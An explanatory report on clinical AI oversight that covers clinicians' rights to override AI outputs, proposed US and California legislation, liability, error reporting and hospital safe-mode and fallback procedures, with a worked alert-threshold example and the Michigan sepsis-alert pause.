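# Safe-mode operation, error reporting and redress in AI-assisted clinical care

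## What stepping out, error reporting and redress mean in AI-assisted care

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest diagnoses, flag patients who are getting worse, draft clinical notes and, in a few pilots, issue prescriptions. All of these systems are sometimes wrong, and health services have three broad ways to deal with errors. Clinicians can step out, which means treating the patient without the AI. Staff and patients can report errors so that somebody investigates them. An injured patient can seek redress, which may be an explanation, a correction, an apology or money. In this report, the developer is whoever makes the system, and the deployer is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses it.

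### Kinds of clinical AI

What a clinician can step out of depends on how much the system does on its own. The oldest kind of system is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong et al., 2026) traces it back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. A modern example is an alert that warns ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

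In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Under FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must address its recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it. This last condition concerns whether the software makes review possible, but a professional on a busy night shift may not have time to do it. The agency has partly recognised this problem and now also considers how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is, as the National Law Review points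 out.

Note-drafting tools write up a consultation for the clinician to check and sign. They recommend no treatment, but their errors can still cause harm because later clinicians rely on the record. One person interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that putting AI-written patient histories into permanent records unchecked would lead to "terrible mistakes" with enough patients.

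AI agents carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might retrieve a patient's records, run a separate program on a scan, look up a guideline and revise its plan based on the results. Fan and colleagues found 557 studies of such systems in medicine. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small panels of experts, with much less from working clinics.

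The number of steps an AI system takes is separate from its freedom from review, so an agent is not simply a more independent kind of decision support. As early as 2018, researchers tested an autonomous system in primary care that diagnosed diabetic eye disease by itself, following one fixed path. By contrast, an agent may choose and carry out a dozen steps but still leave the decision to a doctor. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) ranks medical agents mainly by the human's role. In "assisted" autonomy, the clinician confirms every decision; in "cooperative" autonomy, the agent plans and carries out tasks, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them; in "fully autonomous" operation, the agent runs the whole workflow with minimal oversight. According to the paper, no current system fully reaches the top level. Other scales divide the range into more levels,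 and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts from a level with no AI autonomy.

Systems that decide without prior review exist for narrow tasks. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, defines them by the absence of any mandatory human check between the system's output and the clinical action that follows. A hospital could end up with such a system without buying one, because an ordinary decision-support tool meets this definition if staff shortages mean that nobody has to review its output before acting on it.

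Utah is piloting AI that issues initial prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited, supervised period, and has done so for Nolla Health, whose app treats acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, covering 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The app can prescribe only topical treatments from preapproved pathways, and only to adults without severe acne. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device under federal law, which a state cannot waive. The app does not seem to fit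 easily within the FDA's exemption for decision support, because it analyses facial images and, from the second stage on, issues prescriptions before a clinician sees them.

### Four levels of stepping out

An override is a clinician's rejection of a single output, and some legislators want to protect it by law. For example, a doctor reads a sepsis alert, examines the patient, disagrees with the alert and treats the patient accordingly. The tool stays on and continues to send alerts as usual.

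A clinician may also decide not to use the tool at all for a particular patient, perhaps because the patient is so unusual that its advice is unlikely to apply. In a standing refusal, the clinician will not use the tool for any patient. An institution can switch the tool off for everyone, as a hospital might after a faulty update.

These acts differ in who must agree and what must be ready. An override needs only the clinician's judgement and the authority to act on it. A standing refusal affects colleagues, because patients on the same ward may get care organised in two different ways. Switching a tool off across a hospital requires a fallback, meaning a way to do the work without the AI, and staff who can still work that way.

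*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, covers part of this range. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. That wording fits decisions about a single output or patient well, but it fits poorly when a doctor doesn't want to use the tool at all. That doctor would probably have to rely on hospital policy or an employment contract. The article also requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a "safe state". These duties are not yet binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on which annex of the Act a system falls under.

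Article 14 does not define "safe state", and "safe mode" has no agreed clinical definition. University of York researchers studying how an AI hands authority back to a health professional treat the safe state as something designers must specify for each system. The AI might switch off and stop taking part in the patient's care, or it might stay in "hot standby", ready to take over again. Designers must also decide how long the handover may last and under what conditions the AI can return, and they may need a log that lets the clinician catch up quickly.

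Safe mode here means a preset state between normal operation and shutdown, in which the system hides its outputs, limits them or holds them for approval while care continues. For example, if Utah's acne app were issuing prescriptions by itself, the company could put it in safe mode by again requiring a physician to approve each one. Patients would still get their prescriptions, but more slowly.

### Errors, near misses and harm

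An AI error is a fault in a system's output, whether or not it leads to harm. Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, use the term for any inaccurate output, including output that falls short of the system's expected performance. They distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong repeatedly under certain conditions. Harm is injury to the patient, and somebody could usually step in at several points between an error and the harm it might cause.

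In a hypothetical case, a woman tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The note-drafting tool misses the remark and writes that she has no known drug allergies. The doctor is running late and signs the note. Four months later she arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. The decision-support program there finds no allergy on record and recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin.

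Suppose the emergency doctor asks about allergies before prescribing, the patient mentions her throat, and the doctor picks another drug. The error is then a near miss. If nobody asks and she takes the amoxicillin, her airway closes and the error causes harm. The AI error is the same in both cases, which is why safety specialists want to hear about near misses too. The emergency department's program did what its designers intended with the record it had, so an investigation confined to that program would find little to repair, and the drafting tool would go on omitting allergies elsewhere.

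In a third version, she takes the drug and by luck has no reaction. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, would count this as a near miss, since the patient came to no harm. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) would not, because it keeps the term for incidents that never reached the patient. ACEM, the Australasian college for emergency medicine, calls this a "no harm incident" and gives the example of a patient who receives a unit of blood that was meant for someone else but happens to be compatible. Here, "near miss" has the broader meaning of an error that could have harmed a patient but was caught or did no harm.

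Definitions of harm vary as well. The WHO glossary limits adverse events to preventable ones, whereas PSNet also includes unavoidable injuries from medical care. Even trained reviewers reading the same charts usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred. Two hospitals could therefore report very different totals for similar care.

In the invented case, the family doctor could have stopped the error but signed anyway. Haste is one possible explanation, and another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as the "final filter" and notes that this bias grows under time pressure and heavy workloads. The agency distinguishes it from automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a system poorly because it is so often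 right. As a tool improves, reviewers have fewer errors to find and may become less likely to notice the ones that remain.

### The legal terms

In law, negligence is care that falls below the standard expected of a reasonable professional or organisation and causes harm. A bad outcome alone is not negligence. PSNet describes a patient who had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries. The examination probably caused the stroke, but the doctors had good reason to perform it and performed it properly, so nobody was negligent. In another case, a doctor carried out only a limited bowel examination on a man with rectal bleeding and kept reassuring him as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread, and reviewers attributed the advanced disease to substandard care. For the woman with the allergy, a court would ask whether a reasonable doctor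 would have read the note before signing it and asked about allergies before prescribing. It could also ask whether the clinic had taken reasonable care in choosing and testing the drafting tool.

Product liability claims are made against the maker. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but in many legal systems doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A drafting tool that omits patients' drug allergies is an obvious candidate for such a claim. It is harder to decide what counts as a defect when everyone, including the maker, expects the product to be wrong some of the time.

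A fund or an insurer pays no-fault compensation, and the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The patient usually still has to show that the injury came from the care rather than the underlying illness. The woman in the example could be paid without first working out whether the tool, the family doctor or the emergency department was to blame.

A superseding cause is a later act that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so the defendant is no longer liable. The drafting tool's developer might argue that the emergency doctor's failure to ask about allergies was such an act. Courts often consider whether the later act was foreseeable, and it is fairly foreseeable that a doctor will trust the medical record. If the argument succeeds, the human check meant to protect the patient will instead protect the developer from liability. Contracts between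 developers and hospitals can then shift the cost again.

### Responsible on paper

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* starts from the premise that accountability usually follows the decision-maker, so a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output remains answerable for it. In Utah's pilots, the link between accountability and decision-making is weaker. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, even in the second phase of the refill pilots, when the AI may send a refill directly to the pharmacist. The physician may have approved only the protocol the AI follows and never have seen the refill.

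The arrangement helps injured patients because they keep their right to sue for malpractice, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and each company must carry insurance or set aside its own funds. A name on a prescription does much less to prevent the injury. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's medical board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised.

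Ordinary hospital care has the same gap, though it is harder to see. A doctor with a full clinic may have seconds to check a drafted note, and AHRQ observes that clinicians often have little insight into how an AI reached its conclusion. Clinicians can also lack authority. Mayo Clinic Platform retells the story of a nurse who refused an order to follow a sepsis alert because he thought it dangerous for a dialysis patient. His refusal held because a physician overheard the argument and stepped in. Overriding the AI, reporting its errors and providing redress all depend on whether the person who answers for its output has the time, information and authority to act.

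## The case for a protected right to overrule the AI

Nurses' unions in the United States argue that a clinician has no real power to disagree with the software if her employer can punish her for it. She may be free on paper to set a recommendation aside, but she knows that the hospital paid for the tool and may log who follows it. The unions therefore want a law that protects the right to override the software.

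National Nurses United, which has more than 225,000 members, is among the most outspoken of these unions. In its press release *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, who heads the union's California affiliate, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients". She accuses hospital corporations of wanting machines to overrule nurses and nurses to keep quiet about it. The union accepts that AI could help its members but objects to how hospitals have deployed it so far, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

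Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, argues that employers press health workers to defer to AI that may be wrong, and that the workers then risk professional and legal blame when they follow it and it fails. On this account, a nurse can get into trouble whether she follows the AI or overrules it. Ortega's statement appears in *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill she wrote.

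Some evidence for the complaint comes from a 2024 survey of nurses by National Nurses United. Advisory Board (2024) reported that, among nurses whose facilities use automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Across the whole survey, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Both percentages may be too high, because a union's survey about AI is likely to attract dissatisfied nurses. A nurse who cannot edit a score can still override it by treating the patient as she thinks best, but if the hospital also uses the score to plan discharges or assign nurses, her disagreement does not affect those decisions. Neither figure measures how often employers discipline nurses for overriding the AI, which is the threat the unions want to remove.

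### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on October 9, 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill binds no hospital unless Congress passes it, and it otherwise lapses when the current session ends in January 2027.

The bill defines the software broadly enough to include both models trained on data and older tools that apply clinical guidelines. It covers licensed professionals in almost any setting, including home health aides, doctors with admitting privileges at a hospital that does not employ them, and people who decide whether an insurer will cover a treatment.

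The bill would require each employer that uses such software to adopt a policy allowing professionals to override it "in a timely manner", but does not define "timely". The professional must judge, at the time and within her scope of practice, that the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Because the test is her own judgment at the time, she stays protected even if she is later shown to be wrong. The bill does not require her to get a supervisor's agreement first. Employers would also have to tell staff about the right and train them in how to override the software, when an override is appropriate and where the software is likely to be weak or biased.

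Hospital software can log each time a nurse follows or rejects a recommendation, and a manager could use the log to rank nurses by how often they comply. Another clause of the bill would require the employer's policy to prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough for someone to identify its members. The prohibition has two exceptions. An employer may use the data to inform a patient about a decision in that patient's care, and anyone may use it in a civil, criminal or administrative action involving malpractice, negligence or another breach of law. A patient's lawyer could therefore see a nurse's record of overrides even when her colleagues could not. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it's unclear whether a manager who opens the log herself has shared anything. Employers could still review how well the software performs, although investigating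 a particular error is harder without knowing who did what.

Each employer would also need a committee on the software, with at least as many non-managers as managers and members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on the override policy, meet at least once a quarter, and report its findings and suggestions. The employer would have to review these but would not have to act on them. The committee could not switch off a faulty tool or veto the purchase of a new one, so its power would depend on how seriously managers took its advice.

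The ban on retaliation is the strongest part. An employer could not take an "adverse employment action" against a professional for overriding the software in line with the policy. The term covers dismissal, demotion, a worse schedule, a missed promotion, a poor performance review, a retaliatory investigation and the loss of admitting privileges. A separate clause protects people who complain about violations, give evidence or discuss a possible violation with a co-worker.

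The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each act of retaliation, and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. For complaints to the department, the bill uses the burdens of proof from federal aviation whistleblower law. The worker must show that her protected act contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. She could also sue in federal court for up to three times her losses and ask for her job back while the case continues. The court could also award $5,000 to $20,000 for retaliation over an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against a whistleblower. No employer could force her into private arbitration through a clause signed in advance. The Department of Health and Human Services would separately enforce the duties on policy, training and committees.

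All of this protects the clinician only from her employer. The U.S. Senate bill leaves her open to a malpractice or negligence claim from a patient over care she gave by overriding the software. This is defensible, since an injured patient should not lose a claim because a computer recommended something else, but the clinician would still carry the legal risk of being wrong.

### California's AB 2575

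In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill with similar aims, *Health care services* (2026), known as AB 2575. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored it, and legislators narrowed it several times before passing it. The June 18 version combined a ban on retaliation with disclosure duties and a rule about lawsuits.

Under the California measure, employers could not retaliate or discriminate against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" her override of, or reliance on, the output of a decision support system. The protection for reliance, which the federal bill lacks, addressed Ortega's point about blame. But the word "solely" made the protection much weaker, because a hospital that disciplined a nurse for both an override and poor record-keeping could argue that the override was not the only reason. Under the federal bill, she would only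 have to show that the override contributed. A California worker could take her complaint to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

The disclosure duties shrank the most. An earlier version required hospitals and clinics to give staff a written notice about each system at least 90 days before its first use on patients, saying that workers may override it. The June version replaced the notice with information on request. From July 2027, workers could ask for a list of all the decision support systems in use and a summary of each system's intended use, known risks, training data and validation. Employers would have to tell workers about the right to ask for the list when they hired them and every year after that, but would no longer have to tell them that they could override the system.

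Under the rule about lawsuits, a defendant who developed, modified, selected or deployed a system could not argue that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. If the woman with a penicillin allergy sued after the emergency department program recommended amoxicillin, neither the program's developer nor the hospital could escape liability altogether by arguing that the doctor should have rejected the advice. Each could still argue that the program did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the doctor should bear part of the fault. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so with both rules in place, a developer could not put all the blame on the AI's autonomy or on the health worker who failed to override it.

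### Overrides that harm patients

The nurses supported the bill, but hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed it. So did doctors' organisations (the California Medical Association and the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists). The bill would have required doctors' offices to meet the same disclosure duties as hospitals.

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), an August 18 letter to state senators, sets out the coalition's main safety objection. The coalition argues that the bill would let a health worker override a system "without review or supervision, which could lead to patient harm", and that workers could decide subjectively whether to use information that might save a life. It also argues that employers would have no way to deal with a harmful override, because they could face liability for responding to a clinician's error through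 peer review or discipline.

Suppose a sepsis alert correctly fires, but the nurse thinks the patient looks well and takes no action, and the patient is in intensive care by morning. If the hospital couldn't even question her decision, it would be more dangerous, and other nurses would learn nothing from what happened.

A committee discussion at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, a state licensing board, had raised the same concern in the spring. According to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026), the ban on retaliation might shield employees from professional accountability and put all of it on the employer. Ortega responded mainly by amending the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that she agreed in April to add the words "based solely on" and to state that the ban did not affect a worker's duty to meet the standard of care. She also dropped a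 clause that would have stopped employers from using technology to replace or limit professional judgment, after technology groups pointed out that it might apply to software that already screens radiology images for tumours.

After these changes, the hospitals' claim that they would have "no ability" to address a harmful override looks overstated. A hospital could investigate the nurse in the sepsis case and discipline her if her assessment fell below the professional standard. The sponsors' other answer, from Reding, is that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that nurses are right more often than the software when the two disagree. Which is right more often will vary with the tool and the patient.

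The objection is stronger against the federal bill, which requires only that the clinician judge an override to be right for the patient. The bill preserves malpractice claims, but it has no clause like California's that preserves the standard of care in a dispute with an employer. It also counts a poor performance review as an adverse action. A hospital that wrote up the nurse for missing sepsis could have to defend the write-up before the Department of Labor.

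### The veto and AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. Azra Bihorac, who writes about clinical AI, summarises his message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are outside that office's expertise. He did not mention the rule on superseding causes, so his view of it is unknown.

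Newsom's objection stems partly from the amendment meant to reassure the hospitals. Once the bill allowed discipline for substandard care, an employment official had to decide whether a disputed override was substandard. The federal bill mostly avoids this problem because an official would only have to determine whether the nurse judged the override appropriate and stayed within her scope of practice. But that simpler test protects more bad overrides. A legislature could instead have the nursing or medical board advise the commissioner on the clinical question, which would address Newsom's stated reason while keeping the protection.

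The unions' reactions were mixed. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom had signed seven of the nine AI bills that labour leaders wanted, and that Reding called it "a historic day in California". On the same day, National Nurses United issued a release, reposted by Targeted News Service, that described the veto as "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That description goes too far, because the veto gave hospitals no new power, although it left nurses without the specific protection that the legislature had voted to give them.

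AB 1979, one of the bills Newsom signed, obliges health facilities that use decision support in care to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed clinicians can still exercise their own judgment, as Nonalgorithmic explains. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and applies the state's medical confidentiality rules to health chatbots. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the spring version of the bill required facilities to make sure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system.

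AB 1979 places its main duty on the institution, whereas the vetoed AB 2575 would have let an individual worker file her own complaint if her employer punished her. Bihorac objects that saying the clinician retains judgment doesn't settle what happens when she has to resist a system her institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use. A hospital might satisfy "reasonable steps" with a written policy and a training session, and a nurse who relied on that policy and then lost her shifts would have to seek help under other laws. She is responsible for judgment in either case, but AB 2575 would have made it somewhat safer for her to exercise it.

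### A right with no time to use it

Legal protection starts to matter once a clinician disagrees with the software and is ready to act on her own judgment. Before that, she has to notice the output, doubt it and check it against the patient. The nurse who refused to follow a sepsis alert for his dialysis patient had done all this, and he still needed a physician to overhear the argument and support him. A ban on retaliation would have strengthened his position. It would do little for a colleague who has too many patients and accepts the recommendation without looking closely, because she never overrides the software.

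Time pressure can also lead clinicians to override the AI without thinking. In the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, describes constant false alarms and says it is hard to tell when the alerts are accurate. Nurses in her position may learn to dismiss alerts by reflex, including the rare correct one. The right to override would protect that habit as well as careful disagreement, unless the law also held nurses to a professional standard.

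Employers can discourage checking without objecting to an override. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* argues that hospital managers use AI to measure the "speediness" of care, among other things, and that this adds to nurses' stress. A nurse who stops to examine a doubtful recommendation may look slow. If her manager marks her down for slowness, AB 2575 would probably not have helped her, because she has not suffered retaliation "based solely on" an override. She would have a better chance under the federal bill if she could show that her overrides contributed to the poor review, but not if she had checked the recommendation and then followed it.

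*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes a night shift worked by a nurse called Susan. She had asked not to work it, and has spent a week looking for a staff member who can override the AI scheduling system, but has found nobody. During the night, an alert from a remote nurse sends her away from one patient to check on another. Later she searches AI-written chart summaries and orders for mistakes. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

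Susan is a fictional composite that Wells and Park present as reflecting the experiences of real nurses. They drew up their list of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from workshops. This method is good for identifying the kinds of problems nurses meet, but it can't show how common they are. The system that Susan can't override sets staffing. AB 2575 covered systems that inform clinical decisions about patient care, so it probably would not have applied to her scheduling system. The federal bill protects a professional who makes a decision contrary to an output, but Susan doesn't decide who works which shift. Yet the scheduling system helps determine how many patients she has, and therefore how long she can spend on each doubtful order.

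The rule on superseding causes might do more for rushed clinicians than the ban on retaliation, even though it gives them no new right at work. If a hospital cannot escape liability by blaming the nurse who failed to catch an error, it has a financial incentive to give her time to catch it, or to buy a tool that makes fewer errors. The strength of that incentive depends on how courts divide fault, since a jury could still assign much of it to the nurse.

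Unions can also bargain directly over time. On October 26, 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that runs until October 2029. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, cites the union's summary, which says the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026), recent labour contracts reflect growing concern among health workers about AI in medical decisions. The summary does not make clear whether the AI agreement bars discipline for an override or only states a principle.

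The same contract increases staffing levels across the hospital's units, according to the union. The extra time could matter more to a nurse facing a doubtful alert than a right to reject it, provided the hospital doesn't fill that time with more patients or alerts. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners, who won it after voting 99% in favour of authorising a strike. Nurses without a union have no comparable way to bargain for time, and a statute like the U.S. Senate bill would protect their overrides but wouldn't give them more time.

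## The case for safe states built into the system

The nurses' unions want to protect the clinician who spots a bad output and acts on it. Other critics, many of them doctors, think this still relies too much on her, because a clinician who is short of time can't be the main safeguard against software whose workings she can't see. They want the AI system and the hospital to detect problems and switch to a safer way of working without waiting for her to notice.

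*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. The AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the AI was right. The FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this approach shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors.

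*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) had made a milder argument, warning against relying too heavily on human vigilance and proposing designs that would make it more effective. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet viewpoint, goes further and argues that human review often shrinks to cursory approval, so that it reassures people more than it protects them. All of these are commentaries, and how persuasive they are depends partly on how often clinicians miss AI errors, which other researchers have tested in experiments.

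The critics disagree about the remedy. Some want to make clinicians' oversight more effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what clinicians would need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and later to evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. A few question whether human oversight helps at all. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people assisted by the same AI, though it notes that such tasks leave out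 much of clinical practice.

A clinician also can't detect some failures from her own cases alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, which means monitoring the system's behaviour across many cases. A nurse who gets three false alarms in a shift can't tell whether she was unlucky or the software has become less accurate across the hospital. Someone who sees all the alerts has a much better chance of telling, and safe mode gives that person a way to respond.

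### The steps of a safe mode

Safe mode starts with a trigger, a condition that the hospital and the developer choose in advance. Some triggers concern a single patient, such as a missing blood result or high uncertainty in the model's output because the patient resembles few of those in its training data. The system can then withhold its output for that patient and continue with the others.

Other triggers affect everyone. One is drift, a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate than when the hospital tested it. Another might be a cluster of similar error reports from staff within a week. A vendor's update is the easiest trigger to plan for, because the hospital can find out the date and hold back the new version until someone has tested it.

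The hospital also has to decide what the system should still do in its reduced state. It might stop sending deterioration alerts to ward nurses and instead send the scores to one experienced nurse, who checks each chart before phoning the ward. A full shutdown is simpler, but it also turns off the parts that still work.

Staff need to hear about the change immediately, because on a ward that relies on alerts, silence suggests that the patients are stable. The US government's health IT office, ONC, publishes the SAFER Guides, a set of safety checklists for hospitals that use electronic health records. One of them, *Contingency Planning* (2025), covers failures of the record system rather than of AI, but much of its advice applies to AI too. Hospitals should notify staff by a route that doesn't depend on the same computers, such as a phone tree, and notify them again when the system is back.

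Somebody must then take over the open cases. Patients with an active alert are easy to find, but a faulty system may also have scored sick patients as low-risk, and nobody may have looked at them closely since. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), the guide in the same series that covers AI, recommends logging each use of an AI system, with the version, time, patient, responsible clinician, input data and output. A hospital could use such a log to list every patient the faulty version had scored.

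The fallback for a deterioration alert might be a nurse who measures vital signs on a fixed schedule and adds up a score on paper. ONC wants hospitals to have an established policy for how to do AI-dependent work when the AI is unavailable. Its advice on record systems is more specific, and says each care area should keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. It also says the hospital should hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year, since many organisations probably employ people who don't know how to work on paper. The AI guidance doesn't include such a drill, although staff can also forget how to work without an alert.

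ONC recommends that anyone in the IT department have clear written instructions for switching the AI off and the authority to do so at any hour, so that a technician working at night doesn't have to find a manager first. But the person most likely to notice a clinical problem at night is a nurse, who doesn't work in IT, and the technician she calls may not know what the ward would lose without the AI. For record systems, ONC asks hospitals to name who is in charge during a downtime on both the clinical and the technical side, an arrangement that would also suit AI.

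Before restarting the system, the hospital can run it silently, hiding its scores from staff while someone compares them with patients' outcomes. ONC recommends testing AI on local data before routine use and periodically afterwards. The performance required to restart the system should be higher than the level at which it switches off, or a system near the limit will keep switching on and off.

None of this binds a hospital by itself. ONC doesn't intend the guides for legal compliance. It rates the strength of its AI recommendation as "medium", but marks most of its downtime practices for record systems as "required". On AI, it advises small organisations to wait for better evidence.

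### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital's software scores 1,000 inpatients in a week and warns nurses about those likely to deteriorate. In a normal week, 50 patients deteriorate and the software flags 80% of them, giving 40 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 patients who stay stable, giving 95 false alerts. Nurses check between two and three stable patients for each one who deteriorates. The hospital has decided to switch the software to safe mode if false alerts outnumber true ones by more than four to one.

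| Situation | Patients who deteriorate | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 50 | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |
| The sickest patients move to a new unit | 20 | 16 | 98 | 6.1 |
| A faulty data feed makes stable patients look ill | 50 | 40 | 190 | 4.8 |
| A faulty data feed makes ill patients look stable | 50 | 25 | 95 | 3.8 |

In the second row, the hospital opens a new unit with its own monitoring and moves the sickest patients there. The software scores the 1,000 other patients, of whom only 20 deteriorate. It still distinguishes ill patients from stable ones as well as before, but there are fewer ill patients to find, so the ratio rises to six to one and exceeds the limit. The total number of alerts falls from 135 to 114, so a hospital that counted only alerts might think the software had improved.

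In the third row, a breathing-rate monitor stops sending data and the software fills the gap with an abnormal value. The software now wrongly flags 20% of stable patients, and the hospital again exceeds its limit.

The fourth row is the most dangerous because the software fills the gap with a normal value and misses half of the patients who deteriorate, 25 instead of 10. The ratio still stays just under four to one, so the trigger doesn't fire. A limit on false alarms doesn't detect missed patients, so the hospital needs a separate trigger for missing data.

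The hospital must also learn which alerts were false, and that takes time. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and treats the patient early, the patient may never deteriorate, and someone counting carelessly would record the alert as false.

### Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The university had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, and the load "felt untenable" to them, according to a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

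In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, including Michigan. They compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

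The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the extra alerts may not have been wrong, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study didn't measure the model's accuracy or how the pause affected patients. It does show an institution acting on a cluster of staff reports that the data later confirmed. Clinicians reported the problem and the university had the power to pause the system, which is a better division of labour than leaving each nurse to override alerts one by one.

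The tool had problems before the pandemic too. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of nearly 40,000 Michigan hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, which found that patients had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of their stay after the model sent an alert. That is about seven false alerts for each true one, well above the four-to-one limit in the invented example. The model's performance also varies between hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so a limit that suits one hospital may not suit another.

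### AI that asks for a human

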